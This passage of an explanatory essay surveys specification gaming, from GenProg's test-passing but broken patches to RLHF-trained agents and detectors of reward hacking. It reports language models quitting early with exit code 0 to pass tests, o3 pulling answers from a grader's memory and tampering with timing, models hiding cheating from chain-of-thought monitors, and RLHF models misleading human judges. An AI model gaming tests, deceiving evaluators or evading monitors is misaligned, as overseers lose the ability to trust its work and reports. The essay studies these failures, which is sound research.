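Breaking PHP badly enough to crash the script was thus as good as repairing it. Of GenProg's 196 PHP patches, 167 were implausible. (The paper also gives this number as 138, but only 167 fits its totals.)

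Most of these failures were invisible to anyone watching the tests run, because the tests were reported as passing. The libtiff failures are a partial exception. Because libtiff's tools produce pictures, a person who looked at the output files might have noticed that some were damaged or missing, though test suites are meant to make that kind of manual check unnecessary.

### Deleting the feature along with the bug

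According to Qi and colleagues, so many of the plausible patches were deletions because the test that exposed the bug was often the only one that used a particular feature of the program. GenProg could pass that test by removing the feature, and no other test would fail.

One version of libtiff, for example, had a faulty check for numbers too large to store. One test showed the check rejecting something it should have accepted, but no test required it to reject anything. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Other patches left programs unable to do standard jobs, such as decompressing ordinary files.

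To see how much the evolutionary search contributed, the team built a much simpler system, Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes code, makes a function return early, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. It never had to consider more than 1,700 patches for a bug. This suggests that copying code, recombining patches and breeding the best ones had added very little on these bugs.

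The team repaired the scoring software, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and reran GenProg on every case where it had gone wrong. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all incorrect. After the team added a test for each of those bugs, GenProg produced no patches.

This contradicts the cheerful ending that Lehman and colleagues give to the anecdotes, in which better tests eventually led to properly repaired programs. Both can be true. The web server did get a good repair after one more test, but closing a loophole helps only if the search can reach a real solution. Weimer had written this as a formula, in which the quality of a repair is the lower of two limits:

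repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

Once the tests were strong enough, the repair technique itself limited how many of the 105 bugs could be fixed. A later system from Qi's group could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches.

A repair system that can produce the correct patch still has to find it among incorrect ones. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two later systems and found typically at most one correct patch per bug. Incorrect patches that passed all the tests were usually orders of magnitude more common, so a search that picked at random among the passing patches would usually return an incorrect one.

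### Clues that came before the correction

The 2012 paper appeared in June of that year, and Qi and colleagues released the first version of their analysis about two years and eight months later, on 10 February 2015. They also examined repairs of 11 bugs from the original GenProg papers and judged nine of them incorrect. Some of these corrections took longer, since the earliest of those papers date from 2009. The two correct repairs were in example programs of under 30 lines.

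It is unclear what first made the team suspicious, if anything did. They wrote that they wanted to understand what such systems could do, but there had been several clues.

Earlier researchers had asked why GenProg could fix a bug with a line or two when people had needed a complicated change, but they hadn't found a satisfactory answer. Qi and colleagues' answer was that the simple patches didn't work. GenProg also did poorly in a 2013 comparison by another group, producing patches that passed the tests for only 16 of 119 Java bugs, or 13 percent, far below the 52 percent reported in 2012. The lower rate may not reflect a flaw in GenProg, since it was built for C and it isn't clear how the group got it to work on Java.

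GenProg's creators had also come across the PHP fault. In his 2013 talk, Weimer described cases in which GenProg made PHP crash every time because GenProg's software and PHP's interpreted those binary digits differently, so crashes registered as passes. In his slides, he doesn't connect these cases with the published results. He also advised researchers to ask whether an empty program could pass their tests. The 73 libtiff scripts would have failed this check, because an empty program normally finishes with exit code 0.

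Le Goues and colleagues compared two of the patches with the developers' repairs and found them equivalent in effect, but they acknowledged that they hadn't inspected all 318 distinct patches. The two they compared weren't typical because, according to Qi's team, one was among the handful of correct patches and the other came from a run in which people had shown GenProg where to make the change and what code to use.

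In a separate study, programmers answered questions about code that included some of GenProg's patches, to test how easy the code was to maintain. They answered as well as they did for code with human patches, and with less effort. There is no sign that any of them reported a patch as wrong, but they weren't asked to, and a missing feature is hard to spot in code that otherwise reads well. Missing features may even explain the result, since they leave the programmer less to understand.

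### What GenProg's creators did next

Weimer commented on a draft of the 2015 analysis, and its authors thanked him for it. The creators have since published more about the general problem than about the specific count.

Later in 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr, Le Goues and colleagues, tested GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) on 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated mostly by software. Using a method borrowed from machine learning, the researchers let the repair systems use one set and judged their patches by the other, hidden set, which served as a true objective. The patches often broke things that the first set didn't cover. For programs that already passed most tests, the systems were as likely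 to break a hidden test as to fix one.

When the students fixed their own programs, they also tended to pass the tests they were graded on and fail others, and the automated systems did no worse than the students. This is a fair defence of GenProg in a comparison with beginners, but the 2012 claim was about bugs that professional developers had fixed.

For a while, researchers continued to count a bug as repaired if the program passed its tests. In *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, Le Goues and others published results for comparison with future systems. They listed GenProg as repairing 17 of 24 libtiff bugs, the same number as in 2012, and wrote that they had not examined the results in detail.

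Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues looked back on GenProg in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), ten years after the correction. They don't mention Qi's analysis by name, but they agree that tests are only a partial specification, so a program can always pass them without doing everything its users need. They regard GenProg mainly as proof that real software could be repaired automatically. They also think the field's current practice of comparing every patch with the developers' own is probably too strict.

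Their best example is a repair to OpenLDAP, a directory server. GenProg removed a loop that checked very large request tags, and this removal limited the tags to 127. The developers' fix kept the larger range, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. In another case, a patch closed a security hole in PHP but disabled single-character replacement in text. The team replayed 12,000 past requests and found no statistically significant change in the responses. Disabling a little-used feature can be the right choice when an attack is imminent and nobody is available to write a proper repair.

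That argument justifies some deletions, but not most of the patches, which failed on the inputs from their own tests. It also applies only when someone knows that the repair is a deletion, as when an administrator deliberately turns off a feature for a weekend, and not when the administrator believes the bug is gone.

### Language models and the same shortcuts

Developers now train language models on coding tasks scored by automated tests, and the models find some of the same shortcuts GenProg did. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one. During training, a model learned to make its program quit with exit code 0 before all the tests had run. The libtiff scripts had also accepted exit code 0 as proof of success.

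The researchers had an advantage over GenProg's creators because their reasoning model wrote out its thinking before it acted, and it often wrote that it was going to get around the tests. They had a second language model read this reasoning and flag suspicious passages. This monitor caught many more cases than one that saw only the first model's actions and final answers.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported similar behaviour the same year in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster version of a piece of code. Instead, it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the program had already worked out, and returned that. It also interfered with how its code was timed. A perfect answer in almost no time is suspicious, but METR's evidence was the transcript, a record of what the model wrote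 and ran, which included the code that showed where the answer came from.

GenProg produced only a patch, so someone had to run it and work out what the program no longer did. A model's transcript can make it much quicker to confirm and diagnose such a failure, if somebody reads it and the written reasoning reflects what the model does. But when Baker and his colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it. Google reported a similar pattern in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. After a training run accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

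## The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp

In most of the earlier cases, human observers had no influence on a system's score, so training did not favour behaviour that looked good to them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind instead trained agents on people's opinions of short videos of the agents' behaviour. One agent, which controlled a simulated robot hand, learned to hold the hand in front of an object so that the hand seemed to be grasping it.

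### Learning a reward from comparisons

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human judgements to train agents on such tasks. People compared pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and judged which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to maximise the reward that this model assigned. As the agent's behaviour changed, people compared new clips, and the reward model learned from those judgements too.

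The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

For example, if clip A's total is 2 and clip B's is 1, A has a 73 percent chance of being chosen. If people choose B more often than predicted, training raises B's total relative to A's. The researchers also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but if most people misread a clip in the same way, more comparisons only reinforce the mistake in the reward model.

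Contractors did most of the judging on standard tasks. They got a short description of each task and instructions to judge only what they saw in the clips, and they took three to five seconds over a typical pair of clips. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise strong forces at the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because the forces don't show on video and the judges couldn't take them into account.

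The method worked well for the backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the research, a simulated robot learned it from about 900 comparisons that took one person less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

### A hand in the line of sight

The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

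The illusion works because a picture doesn't record distance. A point that is x metres to the side of a camera's line of sight and z metres in front of the camera appears in the picture at

horizontal position = f × x / z

where f is a constant of the camera. Suppose a ball is 1 metre away and the hand is 0.9 metres away in the same direction. They overlap in the picture despite the 10-centimetre gap. The hand looks about 11 percent larger than it would at the ball's distance, which is hard to notice in a clip of a second or two, especially for someone who doesn't know how big a simulated hand should be.

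The agent didn't need to know anything about cameras or people to behave this way, although *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the hand as pretending. Early in training, the hand probably passed in front of the object by accident sometimes. If people preferred those clips to ones where the hand was far away, the reward model would have learned to reward the hand for being in front of the object. Hovering there is also much easier than grasping the object.

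OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The post doesn't include figures for how often the hand grasped anything before or after this change.

It also omits who noticed the trick, when, and how. Krakovna and colleagues and the public list both attribute the case to the 2017 paper, but the paper never mentions a hand or a grasping task. We can only guess what first revealed the trick. Someone may have turned the simulated camera, checked the distance between the hand and the object in the simulator, or watched long enough to see the hand move away without the object. A judge may have become suspicious, but the judges' choices as a whole must have favoured the behaviour, or the agent wouldn't have learned it.

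The method may have made the mistake harder to catch. Christiano and colleagues usually trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. If all the models had scored the overlap as a grasp, their predictions would have been similar, and people would have seen fewer such clips.

The hand is an unusually clear example of a failure that was hard to see. People who knew the task watched an ordinary video of it and approved. A side view would probably have shown immediately that the hand wasn't grasping the object. The published animation includes the white lines, so it doesn't show how convincing the original was.

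### Near misses in Atari

A reward model can also go wrong when its judges have made no mistakes. In one of their Pong experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that such an agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model may overestimate their value. A short clip of such a rally would look like competent play, and the failure only becomes obvious in a longer video or from the unchanging score.

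Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, studied this problem in nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long. The largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons, which cover at most 6,800 × 2 × 25 = 340,000 steps, less than 1 percent of the 50 million steps in a training run.

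In most of the experiments, a program replaced the human judge and always chose the clip that earned more points in the game. The agents never received the game score, and the researchers blacked it out on the screen. But the researchers used it to measure how well the agents played, so they could compare the reward the model predicted with the points the agent had earned.

To test the reward models, the researchers took one from the most successful run of each game, froze it so that it learned nothing more, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, though a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. Their predicted reward rose during training while their real score plummeted.

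The paper doesn't describe what these agents did. Short descriptions appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, to which Jan Leike, one of the researchers, contributed the cases:

| Game | Average score with continuing feedback | What the frozen reward model rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | Shots that seem about to hit a spider but barely miss |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | A move that seems to lead to grabbing a key but doesn't |
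| Private Eye | 52,000 | Actions that seem to lead to a suspect's capture but don't |

According to the entry for Montezuma's Revenge, the model also gave its reward too early. Comparisons of clips can cause this. Suppose that in every training clip where the agent lunges at the key, it picks the key up a few steps later. A reward model that gives 1 point for the pickup then assigns each clip the same total as one that gives 1 point for the lunge, so the two predict people's choices equally well. But if a new agent lunges 50 times and misses each time, the first model gives it nothing and the second gives it 50 points. Ibarz and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Their reward models matched the real score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, which left room for exploits in games where the agent could collect badly timed rewards repeatedly.

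Ibarz and colleagues published graphs of the two scores and videos of the exploits, but did not say which they looked at first. The graphs alone would have shown that something was wrong, since the lines moved in opposite directions, but the videos were needed to find out what the agent was doing. The videos are also fairly good confirmation, because a viewer can see that the spider is still alive or the key still in place, though a single near miss could pass for bad aim.

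The real score also revealed problems with human judges. In Montezuma's Revenge, the people giving feedback marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball go, because the restart offered an easy hit. The judges got roughly what they had asked for in each 1.7-second clip, but the agents played worse than those trained by the automatic judge.

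### Whether more feedback is enough

These cases support the optimistic view that exploits of human feedback are easy to fix. Adding a few white lines fixed the problem with the hand. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits only when they had frozen the reward model. With continuing feedback, exploits soon appeared in the clips and lost their reward, though performance sometimes dropped for a while first. They concluded that having a person give feedback throughout training effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games.

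Their experiments are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the judge was usually a program that read the real score. The program could never count a failure as a success, whereas people had accepted the hovering hand during training. OpenAI's repair was easy, but someone first had to realise that the hand wasn't grasping anything, and there was no sign of that in the judges' approval.

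*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for research on learned rewards, is more cautious. It argues that a better reward model could in principle remove every such exploit, because there is always some reward function that rewards only the intended behaviour. But it describes whether this can work in practice as "arguably one of the biggest open questions". Dario Amodei, who helped develop the method, told Wiblin that the method was a little progress on one safety problem, and that other problems remained, such as AI systems tricking people.

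The pessimistic view is that watching stops being independent evidence once people's approval is the objective. How much a good-looking video should reassure anyone depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = (chance that a working agent looks right) / (chance that a failing agent looks right)

A video of an agent that looks successful is strong evidence of success only if successful agents look that way much more often than failing ones. This was true of the CoastRunners boat, because a boat that isn't racing seldom looks as if it is, and the boat wasn't rewarded for its appearance. Training on approval rewards failing agents for looking successful, so they look that way more often. If they come to look successful as often as agents that do succeed, the video no longer helps distinguish success from failure.

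A second camera would still provide good evidence as long as its pictures played no part in training. Once the judges use them, training also favours whatever looks right from the second angle. The camera still helps, because it is hard for the hand to look as if it is grasping the ball from both angles when it isn't. For a hand and a ball, the optimists are probably right. It is much harder to find the equivalent of a second camera for a long argument or a complicated program.

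In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using rewards that imitated human judgement. In one experiment, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The answers came from the model before or after RLHF. People weren't told which version they were judging, and they earned more for correct decisions. They approved 6 percentage points more of the answers given after RLHF, although those answers were barely more accurate. On questions that both versions got wrong, people accepted 41.0 percent of the answers given before RLHF and 65.1 percent of those given after.

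If we assume for illustration that people accepted 80 percent of correct answers in both cases, the ratio above would have fallen from 80 / 41.0 ≈ 2.0 to 80 / 65.1 ≈ 1.2. The people's overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of about 50 percent.

In another experiment, students judged programs written by a model. They had ten minutes and could run the code, but their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent after the model was trained. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests the students tended to use, much as GenProg's patches had passed the tests they were given.

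Short time limits probably account for some of this, since the evaluators were already wrong about many answers before the training. But the people who judged Christiano's clips usually took only a few seconds. Wen and colleagues could measure the errors by comparing the evaluators' judgments with reliable answers, which came from people who had read the passages without a time limit and from an average of 34 tests per program.

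*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes training AI assistants on simpler tasks, such as summarising a novel's plot, and using them to help people evaluate harder work they can't judge unaided, such as the whole novel. It leaves open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow as people relied on them to train more capable agents.

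## What gave the exploits away, and how many could be seen

An ordinary video or picture could have raised suspicion in about half of the best-documented cases of specification gaming. But researchers described what first alerted them in only eight of the 25 cases below, and only one of those eight discoveries began with someone looking at a picture of the result.

### Twenty-five exploits side by side

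The table leaves out results that people could reasonably accept as solutions, such as Thompson's tone circuit, the Pinball agent's nudging and the half-cheetah's cartwheels. It also leaves out the 23-metre lens, because its designers seem to have known the length all along.

The fifth column shows whether an ordinary video or picture would have been enough for the first signal, the confirmation and the diagnosis, in that order. For the diagnosis, the viewer is assumed to know the scoring rule too, since no video could explain a score without it. Program output printed as text doesn't count as a picture. The last column covers only the first signal, and "inferred" means a guess supported by some evidence.

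| Exploit | First signal | Confirmation | Diagnosis | Video enough? | Source of first signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Probably the screen | Boat circles instead of racing | Targets keep coming back | yes, yes, yes | inferred |
| Paused Tetris | Probably the films | Game never resumes | Pausing avoids defeat; the rest is a guess | yes, yes, no | inferred |
| Flipped Lego block | Probably the screen | Nothing on the blue block | Reward measured the height of one face | yes, yes, yes | inferred |
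| Circling bicycle | Probably a map of the route | Bicycle circles the start | No penalty for riding away | unclear, unclear, unclear | inferred |
| Sims's falling towers | Probably a look at the winners | Creature falls instead of walking | Falling counted as speed | yes, yes, yes | inferred |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Probably a look at the winners | Impossible speed | Errors in calculating motion | yes, yes, no | inferred |
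| Sims's self-striking jumpers | Probably a look at the winners | Creature shoots into the air | Collision error | yes, yes, no | inferred |
| Krčah's motionless towers | Not reported | Creature never jumps | Standing height counted | yes, yes, yes | not reported |
| Krčah's somersaults | Tenfold rise in scores | Watching the creatures | Measured block rises as the pole turns over | yes, yes, yes | reported |
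| Vibrating soft robots | Not reported | Not reported | Coarse time steps for small bodies | unclear, unclear, no | not reported |
| NERO wall climbers | Probably the screen | Robot on a wall | Bug in the game engine | yes, yes, no | inferred |
| Tsukuba's flying robot | Supervisor's experience | Video | Unidentified physics bug | yes, yes, no | reported |
| Q*bert's blinking level | Not reported | Watching the agent | Probably an overwritten timer | yes, yes, no | not reported |
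| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Near-perfect scores too soon | Fault in the simulator | Force too large to calculate | no, no, no | reported |
| Carbon atoms | Not reported | All atoms at one point | Energy model fails at zero distance | yes, yes, no | not reported |
| Rock layers | Expert looked at the layouts | Expert rejected them | Fitness function favoured absurd layouts | yes, yes, no | reported |
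| Sliding navigation agents | Probably the mismatch with the robot | Tests with sliding off | Simulator let agents slide along walls | no, unclear, no | inferred |
| Evolved radio | Weak, unsteady oscilloscope trace | Signal below the required standard | Circuit amplified waves from computers | no, no, no | reported |
| Organisms that played dead | Copying rates rose | A working test made this impossible | Test always used the same numbers | no, no, no | reported |
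| Poison detectors | Networks had almost no connections | Food signals had no effect | Food and poison alternated | no, no, no | reported |
| GenProg's empty lists | Not reported | Program returned nothing | Tests checked only the order | no, no, no | not reported |
| GenProg's deleted answers | Sudden perfect scores | Programs inspected by hand | One program deleted the answer files | no, no, no | reported |
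| GenProg's published repairs | Not reported | Another team reran them | Weak tests and misread crashes | no, no, no | not reported |
| Hovering robot hand | Not reported | Not reported | Hand blocked the camera's view | no, no, no | not reported |
| Near misses in Atari | Not reported | Real score fell as predicted reward rose | Learned reward overvalued near misses | unclear, yes, no | not reported |

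Some of these verdicts could go the other way. The rock layers count as visible although only an expert objected to them, and the Q*bert bug counts although it appeared in just 8 of 30 episodes. The bicycle is unclear because the answer depends on the camera angle. These are the totals:

| Could a video or picture do it? | Yes | Unclear | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arouse suspicion | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| Confirm the failure | 14 | 3 | 8 |
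| Reveal the loophole | 5 | 1 | 19 |

Most of the visible exploits involve something that moves. Someone watching a video would have become suspicious in 11 of the 16 cases about games, robots and simulated bodies, but in only two of the nine about evolved programs, circuits and designs. Those two cases involved the carbon atoms and the rock layers, which could be drawn.

Watching a video was enough to understand five of the exploits, and in all five the score measured the wrong thing, such as the height of one face of a block. It was not enough to understand any exploit of a software bug.

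### What a video could show and what researchers used

Video could have given the first signal in 13 cases and confirmed the exploit in 14. When a creature falls over instead of walking, the same few seconds of video are enough to raise suspicion and confirm the exploit. The difference between the first signal and the confirmation appears in what researchers actually did.

Four of the eight reported first signals were unusual numbers: Krčah's tenfold jumps, Feldt's early near-perfect scores, Ofria's rising copying rates and the sudden appearance of many perfect programs in GenProg. Two others were an oscilloscope trace and the wiring of a network. The Tsukuba supervisor had only an ordinary-looking graph and a feeling that the problem should have been harder. The eighth signal came from an expert who looked at the rock layers.

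Looking at the result confirmed the failure in three of the same eight cases: Krčah's somersaults, the flying robot and the rock layers. The first two were obvious on video, but as far as is known, nobody objected to them until a number or a hunch gave someone a reason to watch.

In eight of the nine inferred cases, the most likely first signal was something on a screen or in a drawing. If all nine guesses are right, people first noticed the exploit by looking in nine of the 17 cases for which there is either a report or a guess. That share is much larger than the one in eight among reported cases, but it rests mostly on guesses.

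The reported cases may also understate the role of watching. Only three of the eight would have looked suspicious on video, compared with ten of the other 17. With so few cases the difference could easily be chance, but a researcher who spent a week hunting for a bug has more to write about how the problem came to light than one who saw a creature topple.

### A rough check against the public list

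As a rough comparison, 28 of the 62 entries (45 percent) in the April 2024 copy of Victoria Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, have a link in the video or image column. That is not far from the 52 percent of cases in the table above that would have looked suspicious on video.

The agreement means very little, though, because an exploit can be easy to see even if its entry has no link. One unlinked entry describes a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. Other unlinked entries include a robot arm that moved the table instead of the block on it, and an agent that slipped through the walls in the video game Sonic. Judging by the descriptions, anyone watching would have noticed about 15 of the 34 unlinked exploits.

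Age explains some of the gaps. Only two of the 13 entries whose sources date from before 2005 have a link, compared with 26 of the 49 later ones. People who trained agents in the 1990s had fewer ways to publish a clip, and because the column was filled in from 2018 onwards, it can only include clips that still existed by then.

A link doesn't mean that people could see the exploit, either. The entry for the robot hand has one, but people who watched the hand approved of it. A picture wouldn't have helped with one of the unlinked entries, in which a program called CycleGAN had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then back into photographs. It encoded the details it needed for the second step in the maps, using a pattern that people couldn't see.

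The two collections also overlap too much to be used to check each other, because 20 of the 25 exploits in the table are on the list.

### Why a catalogue can mislead

Both sets of cases contain only exploits that somebody noticed. Suppose 100 visible and 100 invisible exploits exist, and people notice 90 percent of the visible ones and 10 percent of the invisible ones. A catalogue of the noticed exploits would contain 90 visible and 10 invisible ones, so 90 percent of its entries would be visible exploits, even though only half of all exploits are visible.

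More generally, if a fraction v of all exploits are visible, and people notice visible ones with probability a and invisible ones with probability b, then

visible share of the catalogue = v × a / (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

The same formula can be used to work backwards from the table to the share of all exploits that are visible. Leaving out the three unclear cases, 13 of the 22 exploits in the table, or 59 percent, were visible, meaning they would have looked suspicious. If people notice visible and invisible exploits equally often, 59 percent is also the best estimate for exploits in general. If they notice visible ones three times as often, the estimate falls to about a third, and if nine times as often, as in the example, to 14 percent. Nobody knows the true ratio, so the table is consistent with most exploits being visible and also with very few being visible.

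To enter the catalogue, an exploit must be noticed by someone who also thinks it worth retelling. Lehman and colleagues called their anecdotes a "greatest hits" collection. If people in the example retold half of the visible exploits they noticed and a quarter of the invisible ones, the catalogue would hold 45 visible exploits and two or three invisible ones, so about 95 percent of its cases would be visible.

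The retelling could also have the opposite effect. A team that sees its robot lying on its back may change one line of the reward function and forget it by the next day, while organisms that play dead are strange enough to be remembered. So the two filters may partly cancel each other out. Still, no catalogue can show how many exploits nobody has noticed. GenProg's faulty repairs were public for more than two years before another team reported that most of them didn't work.

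### Rewards that were wrong on purpose

One way round this problem is to build in the faults deliberately and measure a true objective as well. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. The agents controlled some of the cars on a road, set restrictions during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The agents trained on the faulty reward, and the researchers then measured how well they did on the true one.

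Some rewards included the right considerations but gave one too little weight. Others replaced the goal with something that sounded equivalent, or measured it in only part of the environment. The researchers varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, and recorded whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Environment | What was wrong with the reward | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
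|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for accelerating | no | no |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | no | no |
| Epidemic | No political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
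| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

Five of the nine faults led to worse results by the true measure, and in four of those five the decline was sudden. Agents up to a certain size behaved acceptably, but slightly larger ones behaved quite differently.

The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a ramp. The designers supposedly wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let their car merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. To see why this pays, suppose there are 20 cars (the numbers are invented). If the last car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second, and the average is 20. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 can travel at 22 and the average is

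(19 × 22 + 0) / 20 = 20.9 metres per second

The average speed has gone up, while the person in the stationary car never gets to work.

Anyone watching the simulated road could see that car, but the other failures Pan and colleagues describe would be much harder to see. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but it meant restricting people when few were visibly ill, which lowered the true reward because it was politically damaging. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the treatment still cost more overall. This is a failure if the patient cares more about saving money than reducing risk.

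These experiments avoid the selection effect, since the researchers chose the faults in advance and reported the four that did no harm. They don't test whether an observer would notice the exploits, because everyone who watched the agents already knew what was wrong with each reward. The researchers also picked the nine faults themselves, so the share that did harm, five of nine, can't be used to estimate how often rewards go wrong elsewhere.

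In a version of Riverraid that rewarded a long flight with little shooting, some agents found an exploit that nobody had planned. They used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they survived without having to fly. Pan and colleagues don't say how they noticed the exploit.

In most of the environments, the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated, both early in training and after it. A designer who compared the two on a few early runs might therefore have missed the problem and reasonably gone ahead.

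### Detectors that never see the true reward

In real traffic or a real epidemic, the true reward may be available only occasionally or not at all, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise a bad agent without it. Each detector measured how much a new agent's behaviour differed from that of a trusted agent, one that people had checked and found acceptable.

At regular intervals during a run, the detector compares the probabilities that the two agents give to each possible action. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, it is

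D(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P log(P / M) + ½ × Σ Q log(Q / M)

The difference D is zero when the agents would act identically. If the trusted agent brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, and the new agent does the reverse, D is about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 (using logarithms to base 2). The detector then averages the differences over the run, or takes the range from the smallest to the largest.

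To evaluate the detectors, one of the researchers labelled 74 agents as acceptable or problematic according to their true reward. The figures below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The Hellinger distance is another way to compare probabilities.

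| Fault | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

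No detector worked on every task. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence tied for first place on the bottleneck task but did worse than guessing on the epidemic task. The samples were very small, though. The epidemic task had six problematic agents and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so a detector that scored 45.2 percent ranked 19 pairs correctly and one that scored 88.1 percent ranked 37.

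The difference may arise because an agent can cause harm in just a few decisions. If two agents differ by 0.53 on ten days out of 200 and agree on the rest, the average difference is less than 0.03 while the range is 0.53. In the merging task, by contrast, a car that stays on the ramp differs from the trusted one for much of the run. But the average did badly on one of those tasks too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

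A more basic weakness of all these detectors is that they measure whether an agent is unusual, not whether it is bad. They would have flagged the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, or AlphaGo's Move 37, just as readily.

### What has improved since 2022

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six combined detectors on 15 environments, including Atari games, the half-cheetah and simple grid worlds. Three experts labelled 2,156 runs by hand and judged 21.3 percent of them to be reward hacking. The combined detectors caught 81.7 percent of the hacking, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct. At those rates, they would catch about 375 of some 460 hacking runs and raise about 100 false alarms.

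One of the six looks for impossible scores. It sorts past scores, takes the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up (Q₁ and Q₃), and flags anything above

Q₃ + 3 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

If the middle half of Q*bert scores lay between 4,000 and 6,000, the limit would be 12,000, and a score near a million would be flagged. A score 20 percent above the human average, like the CoastRunners boat's, would usually pass. To catch such a case, Shihab and colleagues use another detector that compares the reward with the true objective. Of their six detectors, this was the one whose removal hurt the results most. But Pan's detectors had to work without the true objective, so Shihab's better figures are partly due to an easier problem.

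Researchers can now sometimes predict an exploit before training. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn from an automatic judge, a model that uses pictures of the robot to score how well it followed an instruction. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on the judge's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised by 10.9 points the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task. When the researchers instead trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, only the success rate clearly rose.

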